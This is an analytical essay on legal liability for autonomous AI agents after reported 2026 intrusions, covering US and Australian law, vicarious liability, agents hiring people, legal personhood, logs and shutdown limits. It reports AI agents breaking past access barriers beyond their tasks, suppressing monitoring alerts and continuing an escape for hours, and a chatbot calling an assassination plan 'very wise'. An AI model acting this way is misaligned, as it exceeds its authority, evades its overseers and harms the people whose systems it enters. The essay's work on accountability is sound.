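Bonta wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named companies would together owe $400,000, too little to deter a firm of OpenAI's size. The other remedies could cost it much more. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from those practices.

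Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026)). OpenAI probably won't be charged. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The absence of an investigation therefore does not show that the access was lawful.

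By early December no court appeared to have ruled on any of these claims, and no authority appeared to have fined either company over the intrusions. No one seems to have sued Anthropic over its three breaches either.

### Computer crime without intent

The main American computer-crime statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A woman who tells an agent to break into a rival's server is guilty because she intends the access and uses the agent as a tool. An employee who asks an agent for figures on medicine spending has no such intention, even if the agent breaks into a rival's server to get them. One part of the statute requires only recklessness about damage, but the access itself must still be intentional.

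It is harder to judge a company that keeps running its agents when it knows they sometimes break into systems. The firm with 1,000 jobs a day could be almost certain that one of them would do harm within a week. But criminal courts rarely treat a statistical forecast as knowledge of a particular crime. For example, a construction company that builds a hundred skyscrapers can be nearly sure that a worker will die, but prosecutors do not charge it with knowingly killing him.

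Australia may change the law to cover this situation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare intrusion. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A prosecutor would then argue about the company's precautions instead of anyone's intentions. Edison notes that the government has not yet said how much the company must have known, or how careless it must have been, to be guilty.

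Albanese's government also plans to make companies report such incidents. At present they decide whether to tell the victim, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Mandatory reporting may be the more useful reform, since prosecutors can't charge anyone over an intrusion they don't know about. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

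### Contracts and employees

The law already has rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. An estate agent can bind a seller to a contract because the seller authorised her to. Software cannot legally be an agent in this sense, because only a person can accept the duties that go with the role. American law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it.

The user may still be bound by what an agent does. Most American states recognise contracts made by software, even if no person reviewed them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

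If a purchasing agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of ten, a seller who knew about the error usually cannot enforce the contract. This rule is harder to apply when the seller is also software. In a 2020 Singapore case, one trader's program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. The judges considered what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, and held that the exchange should not have cancelled the trades. That program followed fixed rules, and it is much less clear whose knowledge should count when the negotiator is an agent that learned its behaviour from data.

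For injuries and damage, the closest analogy is an employer's vicarious liability. An employer usually has to pay even if the employee did the job in a forbidden way. In 1862 an English court held a London bus company liable after its driver obstructed and overturned a rival's bus. The company had forbidden this in writing, but the driver was still doing the company's business, though badly. The model on the Medicare portal was similarly working on the research that OpenAI had given it, by means OpenAI had not authorised.

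Vicarious liability is difficult to apply to AI agents because it normally requires a wrong by the employee, such as a driver's negligence. Software owes nobody a duty of care, so there may be no wrong for which its user could be vicariously liable.

### Risky agents without intentions

The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that, because AI systems have no intentions, courts should judge the systems' actions by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. The people and companies that design and deploy the systems would be responsible for failures to meet those standards. Ayres and Balkin also argue that a company should not owe less care because it replaced an employee with software.

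If a human research assistant had found a way past the barrier on the Medicare portal, we could see that she had behaved badly without knowing much about her inner life. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, OpenAI would owe at least as much for its agent's conduct as it would have owed for hers. California's AB 316 moves in this direction by stopping defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. Unlike Tibebu and Shemtaga's claimed proof of impossibility, Ayres and Balkin's approach doesn't depend on dividing responsibility into shares that add up to one.

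This approach works better for compensation than for punishment, since imprisoning someone for what software did without her knowledge would be hard to justify. Courts would also need a benchmark for reasonable precautions. OpenAI replied to California that every major lab has this problem, which is an argument about the industry's usual practice. But a court can decide that the usual practice is not good enough, as one did with eye doctors in *Helling v. Carey*.

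The 2026 intrusions are easy cases in one respect, because each company both built the model and ran it. When a hospital runs an agent that one firm assembled from another firm's model, a court will have to decide whether the hospital, the agent's developer or the model's developer should have set the limit that the agent lacked.

### Crimes that people carry out for an agent

An AI agent can cause physical harm by paying a person to act for it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where agents advertise errands for people to do. One agent advertised for someone to hand its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona.

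Suppose an AI agent is told to recover a client's car and picks the wrong one. It hires one person to photograph a driveway, another to collect a key from a hotel desk and a third to drive the car to another city. Each of them thinks the errand is lawful. If a human thief had planned this, English law would treat the workers as his innocent agents and convict him of the theft, but here the planner is software, which cannot have a guilty mind.

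Krook considers three versions of the problem.

| What happens | Who could be guilty under existing law |
|---|---|
| A user sets a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it | Perhaps nobody, unless the offence covers recklessness or carelessness |
| An anonymous user gives the instructions, so nobody knows what he intended | Possibly the user, if the police can find him and prove intent |
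| A user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and they hire people | The user, and any worker who knew enough |

Only the case in which the user set a lawful goal clearly has a responsibility gap, though Krook finds one in all three cases. When the user is anonymous, the problem is one of evidence. The user who ordered the crime intended it, and using intermediaries does not make him innocent, though it may make him harder to catch.

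Software can also encourage a crime that somebody is already considering. Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in 2021, had told a chatbot about his plan, which it called "very wise". Krook notes that very little encouragement can make a person an accessory under English law. But an accessory must intend to encourage the crime, and it would be hard to prove that anyone at the company that made the chatbot did.

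Krook would hold users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and make it an offence to knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm. Strict liability seems too harsh for the workers, who may earn a few dollars for an errand and have no way to investigate it. Requiring the hiring platforms to verify who is behind each agent would be fairer, and would also help identify anonymous users.

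### Legal personhood

Software can't be a wrongdoer or a defendant, but a legislature could change that by making it a legal person, as it does with companies. A victim could then sue the agent, which could pay damages if it held its own money. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually be given this kind of status. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and Utah and Idaho have since passed laws that deny AI personhood.

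The most serious objection to legal personhood for AI agents is that it would shield their owners from liability. A company could give a trading agent $50,000, register it as a person and withdraw the profits every evening. If the agent then caused $5 million in losses, the victims could share the $50,000, and the company could deny liability for the rest on the grounds that the agent was the wrongdoer.

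Leibo and colleagues propose a narrower form of personhood. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an agent might be sued without gaining a right to vote or to welfare. Their model is maritime law, under which a court that can't reach a ship's owner can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the people it harmed. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or shut down its software.

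Maritime law also shows how an owner can avoid full liability. American law has long let shipowners limit their liability to the value of what remains after an accident. After the *Titanic* sank, its owner faced claims of about $16 million and asked an American court to limit its liability to about $92,000, roughly the value of the lifeboats and the earnings from the voyage. The owner later settled for $664,000. Any law that allows lawsuits against AI agents should therefore state that their owners remain fully liable as well.

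Seizure is also less effective against software than against a ship, because the software may exist in many copies and an agent may have spent its money. A compulsory deposit would help, but legal personhood would still be useful mainly for agents whose owners are dead or untraceable. It would have added nothing in the 2026 intrusions, where the companies responsible were known and able to pay.

### Records, identity and limits

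Some practical measures would help whichever legal route a victim takes, and the intrusions show what each needs to work.

**Logs** should record an agent's instructions, its actions and the version of the model that took them. A person or an automated system has to examine the logs promptly, since OpenAI took about two months to discover what its model had done on the Medicare portal. The agent must not be able to alter the logs. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

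**Agent identity** is a verifiable mark that links an agent to its operator, as a number plate links a car to its owner. If every agent had carried one, the staff of the Medicare portal could have called OpenAI in June. An agent that is evading restrictions might not show its mark, so websites would have to refuse unmarked agents. This might also inconvenience people who browse anonymously for good reasons.

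**Limits on authority** include spending caps and lists of the systems an agent may enter. Separate software should enforce these limits, because an agent might not follow instructions in its task. Shutdown should also be automatic. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected another escape within minutes, but that the training run continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened.

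A named person should answer for each agent and have the power to restrict it or switch it off. If a company names a night-shift engineer who can't stop a test without permission, it has only chosen in advance whom to blame. Under the anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues propose, the responsible person would write the agent's instructions beforehand and later inspect the pattern of its actions.
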